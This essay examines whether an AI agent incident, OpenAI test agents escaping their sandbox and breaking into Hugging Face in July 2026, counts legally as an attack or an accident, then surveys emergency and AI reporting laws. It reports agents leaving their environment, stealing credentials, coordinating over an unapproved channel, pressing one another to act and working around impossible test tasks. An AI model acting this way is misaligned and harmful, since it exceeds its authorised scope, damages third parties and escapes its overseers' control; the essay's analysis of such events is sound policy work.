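# Autonomous AI misbehaviour as an incident category: attack, accident or neither

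## Attack, accident and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its newest models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Nobody inside or outside OpenAI had told them to target Hugging Face. What people ordinarily call an attack has a criminal or hostile government behind it, and this break-in had neither. But the agents had worked at it for days, so it is also hard to call it an accident.

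*Autonomous misbehaviour* is harmful, goal-directed conduct by an AI system that no person ordered and that its developer or user did not authorise. Much of the law on emergencies and wrongdoing is written for accidents and for harm that people cause deliberately. Whether that law can also handle autonomous misbehaviour became a practical question in July 2026.

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model receives a task and writes a step, such as a command to run on a computer. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or its budget runs out. An operator can start thousands of agents at once, each on its own task, and nobody has to review the steps they take.

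### From the test to the public reports

OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July after an outage interrupted them. The relevant test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In each exercise, the agent must exploit a flaw in a target program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI turned down the models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. It meant to keep the agents inside an isolated test environment, but they left it and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 July. Over that weekend, they gathered credentials and gained administrator-level control of parts of the infrastructure.

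Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion with the help of AI-based monitoring. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said that the detection and response had taken place "earlier this week", that an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end, and that the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model the system used.

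At first, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI staff to odd activity in their own research network, but they did not connect it to the intrusion. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them, which linked the two incidents. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructed the same sequence from a conference talk by OpenAI staff.

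OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, in a first statement that said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). That is accurate for the alert of 19 July, but the alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI learned where else the agents had been only through its exchange with Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had gone about a week without knowing that its agents had breached another firm.

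Two longer accounts followed on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report, and the other came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, whose three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another over a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most later coverage repeats these figures.

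### Why the dates and counts differ

The accounts give different start dates for the episode, but they can all be right because they start from different events. METR and Redwood began with 7 July because the relevant test runs started then. OpenAI starts its account of the intrusion itself on 8 July, when agents regained access to the public internet, which agents in earlier runs had already reached in May. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) excerpted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is nearly four and a half days, but it includes the agents' preparations on computers outside the company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* puts the time spent inside Hugging Face at roughly two and a half days, which agrees with OpenAI's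 dates of 11 to 13 July for the compromise itself.

How the intrusion ended is also slightly unclear. Hugging Face contained it, and the last action the company recovered dates from 13 July. But METR and Redwood found that many of the agents' runs had stopped on 12 July, including all the central coordinators they could identify, so activity was already declining.

Hugging Face counted actions, reporting "more than 17,000" recorded events in its first disclosure and about 17,600 actions after analysing the logs more closely. METR and Redwood counted agents and messages, and found over 70,000 messages, including files. A victim can see commands arriving but cannot easily tell how many agents are sending them, and Hugging Face's investigators wrote mostly of "the agent" in the singular, where METR and Redwood found hundreds. Redwood Research (2026), in its web edition of the joint report, gives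 a figure of 533 agents active on the channel during the period when the attack took off, over 90 per cent of whom took part. The figure of 700 covers the whole attack. Both numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in these tests.

The agent counts are uncertain, and "about 700" is an estimate, though probably a decent one. The three researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the reading to AI systems that they themselves called often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also redact what it considered non-public, though the researchers stated that, apart from the redactions they marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

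### One event under several names

What the agents did inside Hugging Face was over by 13 July. What people called it went on changing for months.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's staff attributed the intrusion to an "attacker" and described the "agentic attacker" as a scenario that their industry had long forecast. They guessed that the model was either a commercial one that someone had tricked out of its restrictions or a freely downloadable one without any. Both guesses assume that a person had obtained a model and directed it at the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* later called this account "the victim's view", which is fair, but it was also the sensible view given the evidence. The press adopted it too. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) grouped the event with earlier attacks in which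 criminals had used AI to write code or phishing emails.

A day later OpenAI described the intruder as a test that had gone wrong, calling the events a "security incident during model evaluation" and an "unprecedented cyber incident". Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* gave lay readers a third version, in which the agent had escaped control. Willison settled on "accidental attack", which contradicts itself but is still one of the better descriptions. Schneier compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, the self-copying program that a graduate student released on the early internet in 1988, and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI with a crime.

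By the end of August, attention had shifted towards OpenAI's own conduct. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the technical report and stressed the signals that the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI itself now spoke of a "warning shot" and of dangerous actions "that no human directed". When California's attorney general sued the company in November, he called the intrusion the "predictable result" of its internal culture, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

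Some of these terms suit the people who chose them. A company that may face legal claims has reason to prefer "incident", and a prosecutor has reason to prefer "predictable". But self-interest does not explain all of the shifts in wording. OpenAI wrote of an "attacker-controlled dataset" in its technical report, though the attacker was its own agent. Its engineers had the vocabulary of computer security to work with, in which whoever breaks in is an attacker.

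### What hangs on the category

The name given to an incident matters because *response law* often sorts events into kinds. Response law is the body of statutes, directives and official plans that determine who acts, and with what powers, once an emergency or incident begins.

The category of an incident decides who leads the investigation, which powers they have and who is held responsible afterwards. When a warehouse burns, for example, firefighters put the fire out whatever started it. If an investigator then finds petrol on the floor, detectives take over. They can search homes and seize phones, and somebody may go to prison. If she finds a frayed cable instead, the matter passes to a safety inspector, who can demand the maintenance records, and the owner or an insurer pays.

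At least four kinds of authority could have led the response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Police lead on a crime. A cyber defence agency might lead if the first need is to get systems running safely again. If the event is a failed industrial test, the natural lead is whoever supervises the company that ran it, if anyone does. If a foreign state is behind it, diplomats and the military become involved. This last case could arise with exactly the same commands in the logs. Schneier wrote that if the same model had come from a Chinese company, "This would be an international crisis."

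Hugging Face went to law enforcement, as a victim of crime would. The authorities' response is less clear. Reuters reported that the FBI had been told, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish when, and the FBI declined to comment.

The powers needed differ just as much. A detective seeks warrants against a suspect, but in the week after 13 July the useful power would have been to make a company halt its tests and hand over its logs. Afterwards, a defendant should answer for a crime and a company should pay for a negligent test, but there may be nobody to hold accountable for a pure mishap.

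Choosing among these categories requires *attribution*, or establishing who or what caused an incident. Investigators usually work backwards from the machine that sent the commands to the organisation running it, and then to the person who wanted the result. In July, identifying the machine and the organisation took a week, and the last step failed because no person had wanted the result. Attribution also mattered for stopping the agents, which was more urgent than assigning blame. Hugging Face could shut them out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and OpenAI did not know that it needed to. OpenAI's August post described agents continuing to work against the company's own research network from 13 to 19 July, until they had full administrator access to a research cluster. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July whose agents these were, a telephone call to OpenAI might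 have stopped them six days sooner.

### Where "attack" falls short

An *attack* is deliberate harm done by a hostile person, group or state, directly or through tools. To Hugging Face, the July intrusion looked exactly like one. An intruder stole credentials, moved from machine to machine and kept control channels open. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had shown behaviours familiar from the coordinated attacks of "traditional threat actors". That likeness is most of what matters to defenders, because they need to find the intruder, shut it out and replace the credentials whatever its origin.

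No hostile person was behind the intrusion, though. OpenAI's researchers did tell their models to hack, setting them exercises in breaking into software and lowering their safeguards for the purpose, but the instruction covered only the target programs in the test. This limit appears in some of the agents' written reasoning, including a passage that OpenAI published: "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF."

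The evidence suggests that nobody ordered the attack. OpenAI has an obvious motive for denying an order, and Forlini noted in August that the company's report left out the exact prompt its researchers had used. METR and Redwood provide better evidence, drawn from about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They found agents joining the attack while recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks, which would be strange if those tasks had included it. Hugging Face, which had every reason to be angry, has not suggested an order either. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the event "very weird and unprecedented" and "quite autonomous".

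### Where "accident" falls short

An *accident* is harm that nobody aimed at, arising from error, malfunction or chance. The intrusion followed a series of errors, as many industrial disasters do. Some of the test's exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve, and the agents that began looking for workarounds were mostly those stuck on such exercises. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers in time. In late May one of the company's teams had seen agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. After the outage of 4 July the company opened a security incident, but the people in charge of it did not realise that agents had been passing messages to one another.

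OpenAI called the models' actions "unintended", a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it had made every destructive call to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

Whatever people at OpenAI did or did not intend, the agents' actions were directed at a goal, even if it was only a passing score on a test. According to Hugging Face, most of the 17,600 actions failed. After each failure, the agents tried another route. They divided the work and shared whatever succeeded. Unlike a burst pipe, which floods whatever lies below it, they singled out one company, for reasons that can be read in their transcripts.

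Schneier's comparison with the Morris worm holds only in part. He called the worm "an experiment that escaped the lab", which also describes the Hugging Face intrusion. But the worm spread by methods that its author had written into it, whereas the agents arrived at both the target and the methods during the run, without any instruction written by OpenAI staff to act against Hugging Face.

The difference matters to responders because agents, unlike a broken part that has been replaced, can cause the same problem again after a repair. Responders who believe they are dealing with an accident will tend to repair the damage and restart. OpenAI did roughly this on 7 July, when it took the system affected by the outage offline, rebuilt it and withdrew the credentials that agents had been misusing. By 8 July agents were communicating through it again.

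### What autonomous misbehaviour covers, and what it does not

Each part of the definition of autonomous misbehaviour excludes something. *Harmful* includes harm short of a catastrophe, as in the July case. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and advise its users to replace their access tokens, but the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, and the company found no tampering with what it offers the public. *Goal-directed* means that the system's actions are organised around an outcome, so if one step fails, it tries another way to reach the same result. One can observe this in logs without settling whether a model has intentions in the sense that a criminal court would need. *Ordered* and *authorised* are separate conditions because a person can permit something without asking for it. A company that lets its agents probe any website has authorised the probing, even if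 it never named a site.

The definition excludes cases in which a criminal uses an AI as a tool. If a thief tells an agent to rob a company's servers and it does so without further help, the agent may work as independently as OpenAI's did, but the event is still an attack by the thief. This was Hugging Face's first theory, and the company could not rule it out from its logs alone. How much the AI did by itself is therefore a poor guide to the category, which depends on whether a person wanted the result. The evidence on that question was at OpenAI, in the agent's instructions and transcripts.

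It is also an attack when an outsider hijacks an AI. Agents read web pages and files as they work, and someone can plant instructions there for an agent to obey. The agent's owner is then a victim too. OpenAI found that its agents in the July incident "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". In one exchange, an agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles a hijacking, but the instruction came from another agent in the same tests. Because neither party was a person, the exchange still counts as autonomous misbehaviour.

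A plain software fault has no goal. A billing program that charges every customer twice will do so until someone corrects the code, and it will not then look for another way to overcharge them. The outage of 4 July belongs with such faults. OpenAI attributed it to the volume of the agents' activity, which overloaded a shared service and made it unavailable. AI agents caused that harm, but it was an accident in the ordinary sense. Within about a week, the same population of agents produced both this accident and an event that does not fit the category.

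## How emergency and incident laws depend on what caused the harm

An emergency law usually opens with a definition of the events it covers. Once an official decides that an event meets that definition, she can spend money, take charge of other agencies or give orders that she otherwise could not. The definition has a *cause-neutral trigger* if an event's effects are enough to meet it, whoever or whatever caused them. It has a *cause-dependent trigger* if the event must also have a certain origin, such as a crime or hostile intent.

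Some emergency and incident laws apply whatever caused the harm, so they can cover autonomous AI misbehaviour just as they can cover a flood. Laws that apply only to certain causes may not cover it, because no person intended the harm. Whether the law has a gap therefore depends on which definitions mention causes and what those definitions control. The Hugging Face intrusion was too small to trigger most of the laws below, but a more destructive event of the same kind could trigger them.

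### Disaster aid in the United States

The Stafford Act lets the US president send federal money and help to stricken areas. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* contains the Act's definition of an "emergency", which is "any occasion or instance" in which the president determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. This definition doesn't mention causes. If AI agents shut down a city's water pumps, the president could declare an emergency before anybody knew who or what was responsible.

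A "major disaster" is narrower than an "emergency". It means a natural catastrophe, such as a hurricane or a drought, or "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". A gas explosion qualifies whether a bomb, a corroded pipe or an AI system caused it. A month-long power cut would not qualify, whether an AI system or human saboteurs caused it, because it is neither a natural catastrophe nor a fire, flood or explosion. Until 1988 both definitions ended with "or other catastrophe", which might well have covered such a power cut. Congress then broadened the definition of "emergency" and narrowed that of "major disaster".

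The president can sometimes declare an emergency alone, but can declare a major disaster only after a governor or tribal chief executive certifies that local resources are overwhelmed, according to *Stafford Act*, a training page from FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Both declarations let the president send help, but neither lets the president order a software company to switch off its models.

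The definition of "hazard" in the part of the Act on preparedness looks harder to apply to AI. As Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces it, a hazard results from a natural disaster or from "an accidental or man-caused event". The objection that autonomous misbehaviour is neither accidental nor man-caused is weak, because people built and started the agents, and "man-caused" does not require that anyone wanted the outcome.

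### Large incidents and terrorism

Some large incidents never qualify for a Stafford Act declaration. According to the trade journal Domestic Preparedness, the attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed a gap in responsibility for coordinating the response to such incidents. President George W. Bush responded in February 2003 with an order to his departments, *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5--Management of Domestic Incidents* (2003).

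Under HSPD-5, the secretary of homeland security coordinates the federal response to "terrorist attacks, major disasters, and other emergencies" if any one of four conditions holds:

- another federal agency asks for the secretary's help
- state and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for federal help
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved
- the president tells the secretary to take over.

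All four conditions concern the need for coordination, not the cause. Bush also ordered a national system for managing incidents "regardless of cause, size, or complexity".

Criminal investigation is the exception. The attorney general, usually acting through the FBI, leads on terrorist acts and threats "by individuals or groups", and the rest of the government must afterwards help to "identify the perpetrators and bring them to justice". An AI agent is not an individual or a group on any ordinary reading, and autonomous misbehaviour may have no perpetrators to identify.

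The federal definition of domestic terrorism, in section 2331 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, also depends on apparent intent. The acts must endanger human life, break the criminal law, and appear to be intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to affect its conduct by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping. Suppose that AI agents disabled a hospital's computers because this helped them to pass a test. The event might look like coercion for the first few days, but not once investigators knew the reason. Because the definition requires only that the acts appear to have such a purpose, investigators could treat the event as terrorism in the meantime.

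The secretary's coordinating role depends on the four conditions, so it would continue even if the attorney general dropped a mistaken early theory of terrorism.

### Cyber incidents

The US instrument closest to the Hugging Face case is *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41), which President Barack Obama issued in 2016. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computer systems, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. This definition applies whatever caused the event. The directive is unusually explicit about this, as its preamble mentions "malicious activity, malfunction, human error, and acts of nature" as sources of risk.

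Whether a cyber incident is "significant" also depends on its likely effects. It qualifies if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to US national security, foreign relations or economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety.

Federal agencies respond to any cyber incident along three lines at once:

- *Threat response* is the investigation. Agents collect evidence at the victim's site, establish attribution, link related incidents, look for further victims and find ways to pursue and disrupt the threat.
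- *Asset response* is technical help. Specialists help the victim to protect its systems, close weaknesses and recover, and they work out who else is at risk.
- *Intelligence support* builds a wider picture of threats and of how to weaken an adversary.

At the time, Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* quoted an official message that compared a cyber incident to arson and the asset responders to "firefighters". The comparison is slightly off because arson is by definition a crime, and PPD-41 covers cyber incidents of every sort, including those that are not crimes.

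Obama named a lead agency for each line of effort in responding to significant incidents. The Department of Homeland Security leads the asset response through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which has taken over the work of the centre Obama named. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. The FBI and a joint task force lead the threat response, because significant incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor" or some other link to national security.

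The reasoning is sensible, but it relies on a guess about the cause. The FBI leads from the start because a hostile state might be responsible, and PPD-41 has no step for transferring the lead if that possibility is ruled out. The directive also gives no agency new legal powers. Each agency uses the authority it already has, which for the FBI is mostly authority to investigate crimes and threats to national security.

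### The air-crash rule

Air crash investigations have a hand-over rule of the kind PPD-41 lacks. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes to find the probable cause and does not prosecute anyone. Under section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, its investigation has priority over any other federal investigation. Other agencies can take part but have no say in the Board's decision about the cause.

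The Board must give up its priority to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the Board's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. Congress added this step in 2000 and told the two agencies to revise their 1977 agreement on investigations.

The attorney general needs only a reasonable indication that such an act may have been the cause, not proof or a suspect. The Board's duty to preserve evidence begins earlier, when a federal law enforcement agency notifies it of a suspected crime. The Board can continue its own investigation after the hand-over, so the search for technical causes need not stop during the criminal investigation.

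Elsewhere in the same title, Congress defined "accident" to include damage to a vehicle whether or not the initiating event was accidental. A hijacked aircraft that crashes is therefore an "accident" under the NTSB's statute, and intent determines only which agency has priority in the investigation.

If an AI autopilot flew an aircraft into a hillside because doing so served its goal, the NTSB would probably keep the case. Giving the FBI priority would require arguing that an AI system's act can be both intentional and criminal, which is difficult. Keeping the case with the NTSB would also be the right result in practice, because the evidence would be in the software and the manufacturer's test records. However, the statutory section has no express procedure for returning priority to the NTSB if the FBI takes a case and finds no crime. This matters because an intrusion by unidentified AI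 agents is likely to look like a crime at first.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency as any of three things: an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in a place in the United Kingdom, one that threatens serious damage to the environment of such a place, or "war, or terrorism, which threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". Under Part 1 of the Act, *Local Arrangements for Civil Protection*, damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, property damage, and disruption of communication systems or of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel.

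The explanatory notes to *Section 1* list a terrorist attack, contaminated land and an epidemic as events that could meet the Act's definition of an emergency if they were serious enough. Bolton Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 short guide* describes the definition as one that "focuses on the consequences of emergencies". That is true for harm to welfare and the environment, but a threat to security counts only if it comes from war or terrorism. Terrorism in British law requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, which AI agents trying to get a high test score do not have.

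This exception probably matters little, because it applies only to harm to national security that does not also affect welfare or the environment. An example would be AI agents copying military secrets without damaging anything. The definition would also exclude human spies who did the same.

Local bodies such as councils must prepare for events that meet the definition. The Act's second part, which has a somewhat different definition, allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations if an event meets that definition and further conditions.

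The European Union's NIS2 directive takes another approach to causes, and in some ways a better one. It obliges "essential and important entities", which are companies and public bodies in listed sectors, to report serious cyber incidents. Under Article 23, which EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, carries in full, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the entity, or considerable damage to others. The entity must then report on a fixed schedule:

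- Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it sends an early warning. Where applicable, this must indicate whether the entity suspects "unlawful or malicious acts" and whether other countries could be affected.
- Within 72 hours, it updates the warning and adds a first assessment of severity.
- Within a month after that, it sends a final report with the likely "type of threat or root cause".

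The entity reports the cause of an incident and can revise it as it learns more. A wrong guess about the cause on the first day does not cancel the duty to report or send the report to the wrong office. If a crime is suspected, the national response team must also advise the entity on how to report to the police.

"Unlawful *or* malicious" is useful wording for AI cases because an act can be unlawful without malice. But someone filling in the form cannot indicate whether a criminal used an AI tool or an AI system acted without anyone directing it. A larger limitation is that the duty covers only incidents with a significant impact on the entity's own services, so it may not apply to a developer whose agents break into another company. Some newer AI statutes require developers to report incidents, which they define differently.

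### China's four types

The National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) applies to sudden events that cause or may cause serious social harm and require emergency measures. It divides them into natural disasters, calamitous accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. The law grades the first three by severity, from "common" to "especially serious", but does not grade public security incidents. Departments act within their own duties, so health officials handle epidemics and the police handle unrest.

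China's Emergency Response Law gives governments different powers depending on the type of incident. Article 73 of the final text, reproduced in *Emergency Response Law 2024 Revision Comparison* (Wei, 2024), covers natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents. It lets governments bring a source of danger under control, restrict the use of equipment, suspend business activities that could make the harm spread, and require people with special expertise to help. Article 74 covers public security incidents and is mostly about crowds. It lets officials forcibly separate people who are fighting, check identity papers, close roads, and put cordons around government buildings and embassies.

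An AI system running out of control fits Article 73 far better than Article 74. Under Article 73, a local government could order a data centre to suspend work and require the developer's engineers to assist. Article 74 could be of some use, since it allows officials to control equipment and the electricity supply within a given area, but the legislature plainly wrote it with human opponents in mind. Under Article 78, an organisation whose own problems have set off a public security incident must send a responsible person to the scene to calm and persuade people, which would do little to control an AI system.

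Some powers apply to every type of emergency. Under Article 83, governments can require any organisation to provide information they need for the response. Under Article 96, they can shut down and fine an organisation that caused a sufficiently serious emergency by failing to take precautions or remove a known danger. The maximum fine of one million yuan is trivial for a large AI company, but a shutdown would be a significant penalty.

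### The triggers side by side

| Instrument | Trigger | Kind | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act, "emergency" | The president finds that states need federal help | Cause-neutral | Federal aid |
| Stafford Act, "major disaster" | A natural catastrophe, or any fire, flood or explosion | Cause-neutral for fire, flood and explosion, otherwise cause-dependent | Major disaster aid |
| HSPD-5, coordination | Any of four conditions about the need for coordination | Cause-neutral | The secretary of homeland security coordinates |
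| HSPD-5, investigation | A terrorist act or threat by individuals or groups | Cause-dependent | The attorney general leads |
| PPD-41 | Harm or imminent danger to computer systems or data | Cause-neutral | Threat response, asset response and intelligence support |
| 49 U.S.C. 1131, start | A transport accident, in a broad sense | Cause-neutral | The NTSB investigates with priority |
| 49 U.S.C. 1131, hand-over | An intentional criminal act may have been the cause | Cause-dependent | Priority passes to the FBI |
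| Civil Contingencies Act, welfare and environment | A threat of serious damage | Cause-neutral | Duties to prepare |
| Civil Contingencies Act, security | War or terrorism that threatens serious damage | Cause-dependent | Duties to prepare |
| NIS2 Article 23, reporting | Severe disruption, loss or damage to others | Cause-neutral | Reports at 24 hours, 72 hours and one month |
| NIS2 Article 23, police advice | A suspected crime | Cause-dependent | Advice on reporting to the police |
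| China's Emergency Response Law | Serious social harm from one of four types of event | Cause-dependent in the choice of measures | Measures that differ by type |

None of these triggers mentions AI. The statutes were all in force in 2026, as far as the published versions show. CustomsMobile's *Definitions* shows the Stafford Act's two definitions unchanged on 30 April 2026, and Counsel Stack's *General authority* gives the text of the air-crash rule as updated through a law of the current Congress. EUR-Lex marked NIS2 as in force in June. China's revised law took effect on 1 November 2024. The two presidential directives are harder to check, because a president can withdraw or replace them without a vote in Congress and the official copy of PPD-41 is on an archived website that is no longer updated.

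### The Hugging Face intrusion on 16 and 21 July

On 16 July, Hugging Face still assumed that a person had directed the intrusion. The intrusion clearly met PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, but it is doubtful whether it was a "significant" one. Many organisations download software from Hugging Face, so tampering with that software could have harmed the economy, but the company had found no tampering. Investigators could treat the case as an ordinary computer crime by an unknown intruder. Had NIS2 applied, the early warning would already have been due, and Hugging Face would have had to report that it suspected an unlawful or malicious act. An attorney general applying the air-crash standard would have handed the case to the FBI at once. Nothing suggested a need for disaster aid, and nobody had made a demand that would suggest terrorism.

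On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. The damage to Hugging Face had not changed, so the result under every legal trigger that does not depend on cause was the same as on 16 July. The event was still a cyber incident under PPD-41 and still too small for the Stafford Act.

The answers that depended on cause became uncertain. As far as anyone knew, "malicious" no longer fitted, though "unlawful" might, depending on whether an act that nobody ordered can break the law. Under the air-crash standard, the case for an intentional criminal act had weakened but could not yet be dismissed, because the only evidence that nobody had ordered the intrusion was OpenAI's own statement. The independent report on the agents' transcripts was five weeks away. A careful investigator would have kept the criminal inquiry open until then while treating the event as a failed test for every practical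 purpose.

The new information would have changed more under China's scheme. If the harm had been serious enough for the law to apply, officials might have treated the event as a public security incident on 16 July and used the police measures in Article 74. On 21 July they would have had good reason to call it an accident and use Article 73, including its power to suspend the tests.

### Where the gap is

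The legal triggers for an emergency response mostly cover harm caused by an AI system acting on its own. An AI-caused blackout or poisoned water supply would set off a response in each of these countries, and nobody would first have to decide whether an AI system can attack. Problems arise later, when responders choose what to do.

Most threat response tasks under PPD-41 make sense without a human enemy. In July, for example, somebody needed to link the intrusion at Hugging Face with the strange activity inside OpenAI, which is what "linking related incidents" means. The remaining task, pursuing and disrupting the threat, applies less well. Police disrupt criminals by arresting them or seizing their servers, and governments try to deter hostile states with sanctions, but none of these measures works on an agent in a test run.

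Habitual secrecy can also do damage. HSToday's *Integrating Preparatory Consequence Management and Law Enforcement Operations During Left of Boom* describes a conflict in planning for terrorism between disaster responders, who want to act early and visibly, and detectives, who worry that visible preparations will alert the terrorist. When an AI misbehaves autonomously, publicity may instead alert the person who can stop it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only after the public disclosure. If investigators had kept the intrusion quiet to catch a hacker, the two companies might have taken longer to compare their evidence.

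Criminal powers raise a more serious problem. US police normally need a warrant to search a company's computers, and to get one they must show probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. This is easy to show when the suspect is an unknown intruder, but it becomes harder as evidence accumulates that no person intended the break-in, unless investigators suspect the developer's own staff of an offence. By then, the developer's logs are the most important evidence. The NTSB can inspect an airline's records without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing, but none of the US instruments described here gives any agency a comparable power over an AI developer.

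They also do not provide a power to order a halt. China's Article 73 provides one most directly. British ministers might be able to order a halt through emergency regulations, but only in a much graver situation than July's. In the United States, responders would have depended on OpenAI's consent. Consent was arguably not the obstacle in July, since OpenAI had every reason to stop its agents once it knew where they were. But a company that disputed the facts, or was weeks from an important release, might take longer to agree.

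The developer's position is the hardest part to fit into the existing plans. By late July, OpenAI was a possible suspect whose help the responders needed. It was arguably a victim too, since the agents had also broken into its own research network. PPD-41 was written with victims in mind. Federal responders must protect an affected company's sensitive information, and they generally leave it to the company to notify other private companies and the public. They can also invite companies into the group that coordinates the response, which would normally include the FBI. A lawyer would advise a suspect to say as little as possible in that group, even though the other members need its information.

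NIS2 has a partial remedy, because merely reporting an incident does not increase the reporting entity's liability. Aviation has a fuller remedy, in which the NTSB routinely brings the aircraft's manufacturer into a crash investigation because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts, but the NTSB alone decides the probable cause.

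## Reporting laws that already name loss of control over an AI

None of the emergency laws described above mentions AI, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, does. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state. Its definitions cover unsupervised cyberattacks by AI and models that evade their developer's control. But it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, mainly because nobody was hurt and the damage was too small.

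SB 53 applies to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

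### Catastrophic risk and the as-if-human test

Much of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

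- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and its conduct is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording about murder, assault, extortion and theft is an *as-if-human test*, a test of what offence the conduct would be if a person had done it. Criminal law is written for people and organisations, so a statute that covered only "theft by an AI model" might cover nothing. The test lets an official classify what a model did without first deciding whether a model can commit a crime.

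However, the test does not entirely remove the question of intent. Whether a killing is murder depends on the killer's state of mind, and SB 53 does not specify what the imaginary human knew or wanted. Suppose an AI system in a hospital changes a patient's prescription and the patient dies. A nurse who did the same might have intended to kill the patient or might have misread a label. To apply the test, an official would have to infer the imaginary nurse's purpose from the AI system's behaviour.

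SB 53 makes no such comparison with a human for cyberattacks. It does not define "cyberattack", but it applies the term to conduct that no person supervises, so a cyberattack in this sense cannot require a hostile person. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this part of the definition well, and arguably the part about evading control too. California's legislature had described this kind of event ten months before it happened, but only as a possible cause of a much larger disaster.

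### What developers must report, and when

Developers must report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

- **Model weights:** someone or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
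- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

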